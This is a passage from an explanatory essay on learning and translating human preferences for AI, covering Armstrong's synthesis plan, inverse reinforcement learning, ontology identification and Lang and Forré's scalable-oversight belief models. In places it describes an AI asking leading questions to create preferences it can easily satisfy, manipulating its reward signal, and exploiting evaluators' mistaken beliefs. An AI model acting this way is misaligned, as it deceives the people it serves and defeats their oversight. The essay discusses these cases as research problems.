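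Armstrong also allows a person to compare a few situations at once. For example, someone might like seeing a superhero film with Alan, tolerate seeing it with Beth and refuse to see it with Carol. This is only a convenience, since comparing the situations two at a time would give the same ranking.

Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. Someone asks the robot, in many phrasings, how much better it is for a cube to be in the cube bin than in the egg bin. Its answers vary, so the preference gets a mean weight and a standard deviation. If the robot answered 8, 10 and 12, the mean would be 10 and the standard deviation 2. One option in the model is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, leaving a weight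 of 8, so that preferences with less consistent answers count for less.

A commenter on the toy model pointed out that people struggle, without realising it, to use one scale for things that differ in importance by several orders of magnitude. Someone might rate missing a bus at 4 out of 10 and losing a leg at 10, without thinking that three missed buses are worse than a lost leg. Averaging over phrasings won't correct this, because the person makes the same error every time.

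### Asking one short question

People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives the example of a writer who is busy explaining an idea and isn't thinking about politics, personal safety or music. The writer could immediately answer a question about any of these, so preferences about them are "accessible but not accessed". The post compares this to Wei Dai's point that translators can't list everything they know by introspection but can use that knowledge when given words to translate.

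Armstrong's plan therefore includes the preferences that a short hypothetical question would bring to mind. He calls such questions one-step hypotheticals. An example is "Would you rather take the alley or the main road?" The question may be about something remote, such as living in space with your family, but it mustn't need a long description that could sway the answer. If the person has to reason through several steps, Armstrong treats the answer as a composite of simpler preferences. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.

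The questions have to be short because asking them can change what people want, or create a preference where there was none. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) thinks an agent could ask someone one or perhaps two questions about a violin before the person's attitude to it changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones. Either could be true, since an hour of questions might help someone notice what the violin means to them or might just wear them down. Stopping after one question avoids wearing the person down, but it also takes away the chance to reflect.

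The risk is greater if the questioner is an AI that will later be scored on how well it satisfies the preferences it finds. Such an AI would have an incentive to ask leading questions that produce preferences it can easily satisfy. Armstrong believes there are ways to remove this incentive.

A sincere person can also give a wrong answer to a short question. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want apples tomorrow, but will want oranges. The post gives this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

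### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, which might seem more reliable than asking them. It finds the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes or actions) that best explains a person's actions. It usually assumes that the person acts optimally, apart from random slips.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, meaning a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

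p(R) = π

For any reward function and any policy π, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can output π regardless of its input.

Suppose Nina always chooses tea over water and water over coffee. She could be scoring tea at 1, water at 0 and coffee at −1, and always picking the highest score available. She could also be scoring them at −1, 0 and 1 respectively and, being perfectly anti-rational, always picking the lowest.

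| Drinks on offer | A rational Nina who likes tea best | An anti-rational Nina who likes coffee best |
|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | Tea, because 1 is higher than −1 | Tea, because −1 is lower than 1 |
| Tea and water | Tea, because 1 is higher than 0 | Tea, because −1 is lower than 0 |
| Water and coffee | Water, because 0 is higher than −1 | Water, because 0 is lower than 1 |

Watching Nina choose from any more menus would not show which of the two explanations is right. An AI trying to please her would still have to choose between them, because it would serve tea under the first and coffee under the second.

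The same trick works for planners with ordinary human biases. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

So every explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two other unhelpful explanations that always fit. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In the other, the person always does exactly what they want, even when they leave their keys at home.

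When explanations fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex. The reflex explanation needs little more than a description of what the person does, so it is one of the simplest. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, although someone could contrive a language in which the right explanation had the shortest program.

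Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, experimenters found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation of someone's shopping would have to include such facts.

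We can easily rule out the anti-rational Nina by assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would predict. But her behaviour can't confirm that assumption, and the assumption doesn't rule out the explanation that she wanted to forget her keys. The practical difficulty is deciding which actions are mistakes, and the theorem shows that more observation won't settle this unless we assume something about how people plan. People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some assumptions, which the two call normative assumptions.

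### Alice's poker hand

An appendix to the same paper shows how looking inside a person could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of hidden cards would beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

Alice might want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she might want Bob, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he had the better hand and she hoped to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She is trying to win the hand in the first case and lose it in the second, and she is rational in both.

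Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number labelled "Alice's chance of winning" in the second program tracks Bob's chance instead. The same code then calls when Bob is likely to lose, so Alice wants money after all and prefers reading faces to counting cards. A person's brain has no labels, so someone has to ground its states causally before they can say what the person prefers.

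Armstrong's plan generalizes this approach with its own normative assumption, which defines a person's basic preferences as the comparisons they make inside their mental models. He accepts that nothing in nature requires this definition. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that people's actions and words can both misrepresent their preferences. When people knowingly lie, for instance, what they say differs from what they are modelling. The assumption implies that two people who would behave identically in every situation might still want different things.

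This assumption is sensible, but it includes a less obvious one about rationality. Suppose a scan finds that Alice's brain marks one imagined outcome with pattern A and another with pattern B. To tell which pattern means "better", we would probably check which outcome she tries to bring about, and this assumes that she isn't anti-rational. Internal models alone therefore don't settle which interpretation of her preferences is right. They still help a lot, because a few weak assumptions about what the patterns mean could then explain many separate choices.

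### Why rough grounding is often enough

In the interview, Armstrong applied his prediction test to brain states. If a pattern of neural firing stands for rabbits, it should predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. The second prediction matters because people often think about things that aren't there.

Such tests will rarely identify a concept exactly. Suppose a pattern occurs whenever someone decides against walking down an alley. It might stand for "dark", "deserted" or "dangerous", each of which connotes the others. Armstrong argues that this ambiguity doesn't matter much, because partial preferences usually concern ordinary situations. On an ordinary night the alley is dark, deserted and dangerous, so an AI that picked any of the three would correctly predict that the person wants to take the main road.

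The concepts can be vague too. Armstrong admits that "cinema" has no precise definition, but he expects a cinema to go dark and have a projector. An open stretch of the Sahara with no seats, sound or screen is clearly much less of a cinema.

Rough grounding is therefore good enough for finding out what somebody prefers on a normal evening, but not if the AI plans to change the circumstances, for example by installing floodlights in the alley. The alley would then be deserted but not dark, and the AI would need to know whether the person minded the darkness or the emptiness. People may also differ in ways that ordinary situations don't reveal. In the *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot meets a purple object with twenty flat faces. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, so the robot relies on its next strongest association, sharp edges, and treats the object as closer to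 a cube. A robot with different associations might have treated it as closer to an egg, even though both robots would have sorted the usual objects identically.

### Planning with part of a maze

Armstrong's plan depends on people thinking with small models that leave most of the world out. There is good experimental evidence that they do this when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified model a construal. A person crossing a living room might consider the coffee table and ignore the couch. They propose that people choose construals by weighing how well the resulting plan works against how much they have to think about:

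value of a construal = utility of its plan in the real task − number of effects considered

In their experiments, people moved a dot to a goal through mazes with seven obstacles each, and every step reduced a plan's value by 1. Suppose the shortest route takes 12 steps and a person can find it by considering only two of the obstacles. Each obstacle considered also subtracts 1, so, ignoring a small discount on later steps, that construal is worth −12 − 2 = −14. Considering all seven gives the same route but is worth only −19. Considering none is worse still if the plan runs into an obstacle.

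In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings broadly matched the theory's predictions. But people may just remember obstacles that were close to their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes where some important obstacles were far from the best route. They also tested memory directly by asking which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The answers again matched the theory's predictions.

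Ho and colleagues also ran two control groups. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. What these groups remembered didn't fully account for what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at. The theory also remained a significant predictor when the researchers included ten alternative explanations.

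This strongly supports the claim that people plan with simplified models, at least in small visual puzzles. It is weaker evidence on whether preferences are also part of those models, because the experimenters supplied the goal, and in the theory a construal leaves out causes and effects but keeps the full utility function. Armstrong needs the stronger claim that what a person values is also expressed in terms of the simplified model.

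*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes how people find a good construal without first considering everything, which Ho and colleagues didn't try to explain. In the paper's computer model, a person begins to simulate what will happen, and the simulation guides where they look. When they notice an object that matters, they add it to their representation and continue simulating. The model makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects.

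If people build all their contextual models this way, a person may have no finished model before they start thinking about a question. A brain scan taken beforehand would not find one, which is a reason to use hypothetical questions. But the wording of a question could affect which objects the person considers, and so which preference they report.

### When a detour looks like a preference

An observer who ignores these simplifications can infer the wrong preference. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes the person knows it is a bike lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

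The main example is a woman who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but on some trips she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so on those trips she goes to the restaurant.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning asks which reward function R makes her path ζ likely, given how the city really works. Rane and colleagues infer R together with her construal of the city, T̃:

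P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose we see her go to the bakery on one trip, when it is easy to reach, and to the restaurant on two trips when the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building. Suppose also that she picks her less preferred option 5% of the time when both seem reachable. The probability of these three trips is then:

| | She prefers the bakery | She prefers the restaurant |
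|---|---|---|
| She knows about the unlocked buildings | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| She doesn't know | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the first row, and starts with no view about her taste, will be 95% confident that she prefers the restaurant, but one who initially considers all four possibilities equally likely will be about 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

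Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on three small grids. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference in the case that matches this example, while the joint method got it right. They also give a limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ γ R_max D / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's picture of the world departs from the truth, and γ is the weight of each later step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times larger. The limit describes the worst case, and the typical error may be smaller.

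Finally, they showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each traveller preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% answered correctly. In the hard case, 70% did, which is well above chance, but 30 people still misread the traveller's preference in a very simple puzzle.

The impossibility result still applies to the joint method. Rane and colleagues told their participants that travellers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and the algorithm assumes something similar. Without this normative assumption, an anti-rational traveller would fit the paths too. The algorithm also considered only a few hand-written construals, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook.

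### Interpreting the person

Steiner doubted that extracting a preference together with the model behind it could work as a separate early step. He asked whether it might already require a general "artificial intentional stance", a machine version of the way people understand each other by ascribing beliefs and desires. He sees this stance as a family of strategies for modelling and dealing with people, much richer than assuming that everyone is a rational maximiser.

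One of his reasons is that human values appear only at a level of description between biology and population statistics. An AI trained purely to predict people may do best with a more detailed description. It might predict every step of someone's walk around the alley from their neural activity, without containing anything that corresponds to "afraid of muggers". A commenter on the *Full toy model for preference learning* described a similar trade-off. A model with too many layers between data and desires may predict well but contain nothing we can identify as a desire, while one with too few won't fit how people behave.

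Armstrong would use several kinds of evidence to find the right description. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he suggested having people write down what they are thinking while researchers record changes in their brains. He also expects people's judgements to help, because they interpret one another in very similar ways.

These suggestions are reasonable, but anyone who makes them largely accepts Steiner's point. A note such as "I was worried about the alley" is useful only to a reader who already understands worry. The method therefore needs an interpreter from the start, and its results can't be more trustworthy than that interpreter. The interpreter may not need to be perfect, though. Most of Rane and colleagues' participants inferred both what a traveller wanted and what the traveller had overlooked, using only a few simple assumptions.

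### Whether there is anything to check against

Another commenter on Armstrong's plan made the more radical objection that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of those atoms. On this view, the description belongs to the AI's model of the person, so once we have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. The commenter thought the real task was to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

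Even if the first part of the argument is right, an AI can still be wrong about a person's preferences. Temperature also appears only in a simplified description of atoms, but a thermometer can still give a wrong reading. If an AI models someone as liking dark alleys, but the person crosses the road to avoid them, tells friends to do the same and sweats when forced into one, the model is wrong by any ordinary standard.

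Physicists agree on which simplified description gives the temperature, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many descriptions of a person fit all of their behaviour. Normative assumptions rule out most of these, and the remaining descriptions will nearly always agree on a simple comparison like the one about the alley. They are less likely to agree on how much weight the person gives each preference. Someone may be quite sure that they fear muggers and would like to be rich, yet have no idea how much money would make up for a nightly walk down the alley. Any figure they name may depend on the wording of the question, and there may have been no fact about them before the question was asked that made one figure right.

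## Restating a human preference in the AI's own ontology

Suppose researchers have found one of a person's preferences, worked out what its parts refer to in the person's mental model, and estimated its strength. An AI still can't act on the preference, because it is about features of the person's ontology and the AI plans with states in its own ontology.

### From features to states

A translation needs a set of human features f, such as "rich" and "not rich", of which exactly one holds at a time. It also needs a function u that gives each feature a utility. On the other side are the states s of the AI's native ontology. A map connects the two by giving P(f | s), the probability that feature f holds when the AI's model is in state s. The utility of an AI state is then

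U(s) = Σ_f P(f | s) u(f)

In words, it is the average utility of the human features, weighted by how likely each one is in that state.

In this invented example, a person gives "rich" a utility of 10 and "not rich" a utility of 0. The AI's states contain everyone's bank balance and the price of everything, but no variable for "rich". Three programmers each propose a map from the AI's states to the probability that the person is rich. Each map sets that probability at 90% if a condition holds and 10% otherwise. The first programmer's condition is that the person has more than a million in the bank, the second's is that the person's money would support them for twenty years at current prices, and the third's is that the person has more money than 99% of people. Under each map, a state has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 if the condition holds, and 1 if it doesn't.

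| State | Bank balance | Purchasing power | Rank among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year, with 2 million in the bank | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| An ordinary year, with 5,000 in the bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperinflation multiplies every price and balance by 1,000, so the 5,000 becomes 5 million | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, except that nearly everyone else's savings become worthless | 9 | 1 | 9 |

No amount of data from ordinary years would show which map is right. Yet an AI with the third map would rate ruining everyone else as highly as making the person rich.

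Making the AI unsure which map is right helps only a little. Suppose it gives purchasing power a weight of 0.5, bank balance 0.3 and rank 0.2. The last state is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. An honest investment plan with a 40% chance of reaching the first state, and otherwise the second, is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. So the AI would prefer a ruinous plan that was certain to bring about the last state. If it instead judged each plan by its lowest score on any map, the ruinous plan would score 1 and the investment 4.2. But this cautious rule would also reject good plans whenever they scored poorly on one bad map.

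### Where the utilities come from

The formula needs a number for every feature, but people mostly have comparisons. Armstrong's first definition of a partial preference could compare only two values of a feature, so it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better". He then switched to preorders. A preorder is a relation ≤ ("is no better than") in which every world is no better than itself, and if w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃, then w₁ ≤ w₃. It can leave many pairs of worlds uncompared. The preference about smiling compares two worlds only if they differ at most in how many people smile.

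In simple cases like this one, the worlds fall into separate chains, each running from worst to best. Armstrong gives neighbouring worlds in a chain values that are 2 apart and centres the values on zero, so a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other gets 0. This turns the partial preference into a full one, because every possible world now has a number.

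Some preferences are circular. Armstrong's example is someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Armstrong treats all the worlds in such a loop as equally good. When chains branch or merge, he chooses the utilities that respect every ranking and keep the steps as even as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared steps while holding their total fixed.

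A commenter objected that centring every chain on zero can give absurd results. Suppose someone prefers more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a better safety net when they live in extreme poverty. These preferences produce two chains with the same average, so the best world in which they live in extreme poverty gets a higher utility than the worst world in which everyone's basic needs are met. Armstrong answered that the person also has a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse, and that adding it would correct the total.

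Another commenter's objection matters more for translation. In the chains A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z, D gets a utility of 3 and Z gets 2. If we add two copies of X that differ from it by the position of a single atom, and the person very slightly prefers the original, the second chain has five worlds and Z gets 4, more than D. Armstrong replied that he would treat the tiny preferences among the copies as a separate partial preference with a very low weight. That fixes the example, but the utilities still depend on how finely an ontology divides the world, and an AI's ontology may divide it much more finely than a person's. It seems safer to assign the utilities in the person's ontology first and then map them to the AI's. Armstrong later replaced this version of the method.

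*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can formalise human values as a utility function. It argues that values are mostly implicit, and that the mechanisms behind them evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to write down u by hand, but a weaker reason to think that no such function could exist, because the context can be part of the state, and any consistent ranking of finitely many states can be expressed in numbers. People's rankings are often inconsistent, but Armstrong plans to construct a utility function, a form he chose because he expects it to remain stable when an AI modifies itself.

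### Reading another agent's symbols

Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A, the undeciphered Cretan script, shows where a map between two ontologies might come from. Let g_A be the correspondence between features of the world and the writer's symbols, and g_B the correspondence between features of the world and the reader's symbols. A short text in both languages gives the reader part of

g_B ∘ g_A⁻¹

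which goes from the writer's symbol back to the thing in the world, and from there to the reader's symbol. A commenter pointed out that a bilingual text covers only a tiny share of the features, so the reader has to work out the rest from how the symbols relate to one another.

In preference grounding, the person writes the symbol and the AI reads it. The AI has to trace the symbol back to what it tracks in the world, then find its own variable for the same thing. This works well for "horse" if both have a variable that tracks horses. It works badly for "rich", because the person's symbol traces back to several things that usually occur together.

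The AI also can't observe the person's correspondence directly. In Armstrong's account of one agent, B, reading the symbols of another, A, B considers many hypotheses about what A has experienced (h), how A's symbols depend on that experience (g), and how A thinks the features are related (Q). B then averages over them:

P_B(A's feature = n) = Σ P(A's feature = n | h, g, Q) P_B(h, g, Q)

Suppose B knows that a room contains one person and one very convincing humanoid robot, and wants to know how many people A thinks are there. B thinks there is a 30% chance that the light was too poor for A to tell the robot from a person. B should then assign a 30% probability to A thinking there are two people.

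In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine described a case in which observing a speaker may not be enough to decide between two meanings of a word. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always occur together. Armstrong adds a speaker who has only ever seen white rabbits. For this speaker, "gavagai" could mean "white rabbit", or it could mean "rabbit" while the speaker also believes that all rabbits are white. The speaker would behave the same way in either case.

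Armstrong thinks that two readings which always give the same predictions are equivalent. This is reasonable for an AI that only predicts the speaker, but the readings stop being equivalent once the AI can create cases that the speaker has never seen. Suppose the speaker wants there to be as many gavagai as possible, and the AI can breed rabbits. If it counts rabbit parts as gavagai, it has a reason to breed rabbits with extra toes. If it counts only white rabbits, it has no reason to breed brown ones.

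### Variables that may match nothing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an agent that has a causal model of the world and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the causal model are latent, which means the agent infers them and doesn't observe them directly. For example, our eyes detect light, from which we infer trees, cars and other people.

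People's preferences are about the true values of these latent variables, rather than anyone's estimates of them. You may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though you will never find out. You can also value the happiness of people you have never thought about. No one can infer this from your choices if none of them affects those people.

Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. Sometimes nothing corresponds to a latent variable. For example, he asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts.

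An AI can plan with the person's model of the world or with its own, and either choice causes a problem. Suppose someone in eighteenth-century Rome wants to keep "bad air" out of the house because they believe it causes fevers. If the AI plans with the person's model, it doesn't have to translate the preference. It could search for ways to keep out bad air far more thoroughly than the person could, but it would burn herbs and seal windows, and the family could still catch malaria. A modern model has variables for smells, mosquitoes and parasites but none for bad air, so an AI that plans with it would first have to translate the preference.

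Here "mosquitoes" is clearly the best translation, but we know this only because the person wanted to avoid fevers. We used that second preference to choose the map for the first. This works when the person wants something for the sake of something else, but it doesn't help if the person simply wants ghosts to be happy.

A commenter on Armstrong's plan gave the harder example of valuing positive conscious experiences. The commenter had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend the preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong replied that this was a problem for the symbol grounding part of the plan, and agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

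Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person marks down the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reported them. The AI then learns to prefer unreported killings. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict what those actions do, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which premodern people had no concept of.

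Wentworth thinks the problem may be solvable. "Tree" seems to refer to a real pattern, because examining one tree tells you a lot about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. He develops the idea in his later work on natural latents, which are variables that different models should have in common.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up post, argues that an approximate translation is almost never enough, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. The rank map illustrates this, since it was accurate in every ordinary year. Armstrong is more optimistic, and thinks an AI with a poor approximation of his synthesised utility function would still avoid terrible outcomes, because any failure that is obvious to us would also be obvious to a very intelligent AI.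 This is plausible only if the AI is trying to work out what the ideal synthesis would produce. If it instead maximises a function computed earlier, it may detect the failure but have no reason to avoid it.

### A corridor with one more location

The same problem can arise within a single agent that improves its own model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

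An agent could avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its sensory input, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

His own method is to find a map φ that takes each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U ∘ φ. This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with old states in place of human features.

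To find φ, de Blanc requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be matrices that describe how action x changes the state in the old and new models, let A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of what the agent will see in each state, and let φ⁻¹ be a map from the old states to the new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should satisfy

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

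along with the corresponding conditions in the other direction. In the first condition, the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

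He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A simple search for the best maps, starting from random values, found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new centre almost evenly between the two old middle locations (0.503 and 0.496 probability). The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

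The map works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to be as far as possible from both ends, the two middle locations in the old corridor would tie, each with a utility of 1. De Blanc's map then gives the three middle locations of the new corridor utilities of 1, 0.999 and 1. But the centre is further from the nearest end than the other two, so it should have the highest utility. The old utility function didn't have to distinguish between the middle locations, and translating it state by state can't recover the goal behind it.

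De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and isn't practical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, because it matches two models by comparing what each predicts the agent will see after the same action. This is a serious limitation for preference grounding, since a person and an AI have different senses and can do different things.

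### Carbon after nuclear physics

Human values may be hard to translate because they are complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser is a thought experiment that removes this complication by using a simple goal. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, sets the task of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an enormously powerful computer. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms.

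Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this is still hard. A programmer may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or how to find diamond inside the AI's model. In its example, a programmer who knows about atoms but not nuclear physics builds an AI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The AI represents each carbon atom by the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is then easy, because the program can look for 6s with exactly four other 6s on their lists.

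The AI then observes the results of experiments in nuclear physics. We would want it to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, and to go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and reports that nobody has a formula for it. This AI can only consider universes made of atoms, so its simplest hypothesis is that it lives in a classical universe containing a gigantic computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. It would therefore try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it's hard to say what it would do in our universe.

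Arbital adds that the AI would behave the same way if it could consider universes made of quarks but gave all of them the same utility. It would then care only about the tiny chance that carbon atoms are fundamental. Similarly, if an AI wants ghosts to be happy and no other preference is at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance that ghosts exist would be enough to determine what it does.

Better physics also raises questions that didn't come up under the old definition. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. *Diamond maximizer* counts it as carbon, since its definition allows any number of neutrons. *Ontology identification problem* says whether to count it is a real question, like whether chimpanzees are people. Chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities we value in people but lack others, such as language with recursive grammar. More neuroscience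 won't settle how much to care about them, because redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is a decision about values.

An AI could ask its programmers about such cases, but "programmer" is also a concept in its ontology. If it defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it might be unable to find any after its ontology changed. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to appear well before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may change how it represents diamonds just to compute more efficiently.

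### What the evaluator believes

The agents in the last two examples already had a utility function. An AI usually has to infer one from people's feedback, which depends on what those people believe happened. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to learn from such feedback. They call a complete record of what the AI did and what happened a trajectory, ξ. Let λ(ξ, f) be how strongly feature f is really present in the trajectory, and R(f) how much the person likes that feature. The trajectory's value to the person is

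G(ξ) = Σ_f λ(ξ, f) R(f)

This has the same form as the formula for U(s), with strengths instead of probabilities. But the person sees only an observation o, and believes the features have strengths ε(o, f). Their feedback is therefore

F(o) = Σ_f ε(o, f) R(f)

A human belief model consists of the features, λ, ε, and the set of reward functions R considered possible. Anyone who knows the model and the feedback can try to solve the second equation for R and then substitute that R into the first.

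In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviewing computer code misses a security vulnerability. To use invented ratings, the evaluator gives the program 5 because they think it is valid and safe. This shows that R(valid) = 5 but nothing about R(vulnerable), so an AI could wrongly infer that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities. Later the evaluator spots a vulnerability in another valid program and gives it −3. So R(vulnerable) must be −8, and the first program was really worth 5 − 8 = −3. An AI that knows what the evaluator believed can work this out even if the evaluator never notices the mistake.

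Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the value of every trajectory, so that any change to R that leaves all the feedback the same also leaves all the values the same. In practice, the evaluator has to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time.

Nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when another model could stand in for the true one. A model with its own features, strengths λ̂ and beliefs ε̂ *covers* the true model if, for every possible R in the true model, it has a possible R̂ such that

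Σ λ̂ R̂ = Σ λ R for every trajectory, and Σ ε̂ R̂ = Σ ε R for every observation.

So the stand-in can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They prove that if the stand-in covers the true model and is itself complete, then any possible R̂ that reproduces the person's feedback also gives the true value of every trajectory. The stand-in is guaranteed to cover the true model if there is a linear translation from its features to the person's that gets both the real strengths and the believed strengths right, even if nobody has found that translation.

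This partly resolves Wentworth's dilemma, because the AI can describe what happened with its own features while still tracking what the person thinks happened. But the theorem assumes there is a fact about how strongly each of the person's features is present in every trajectory. This assumes away much of the problem in cases like "rich" during hyperinflation or happy ghosts.

The theory does correctly identify what is missing in the earlier example, though. Let the AI's features be a large balance, high purchasing power and high rank, each either 1 or 0, and suppose the person sees all three correctly. In ordinary years all three are 1 or all three are 0. If the person rates a year with all three at 10, we learn only that the rewards for the three features add up to 10. The model isn't complete, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Now suppose the person also rates the two kinds of hyperinflation,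 giving 0 when only the balance is large and 1 when both balance and rank are high. The reward must then be 0 for balance, 1 for rank and 9 for purchasing power.

So three ratings are enough, but two of them are about situations the person may never have experienced. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, for good reason, but those are the answers we need to choose between the maps.

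Lang and Forré also suggest how to build a stand-in model. The internal activations of a very capable AI model would provide λ̂. Activations from the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version would provide ε̂. A linear function would learn to predict the person's feedback from the second set of activations, then calculate true values from the first. They present this as a preliminary idea and haven't tested it. They note that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its activations in the right way. The guarantee also weakens if people only compare two options, as they usually do in practice, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the ratings.

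### The AI's own symbols

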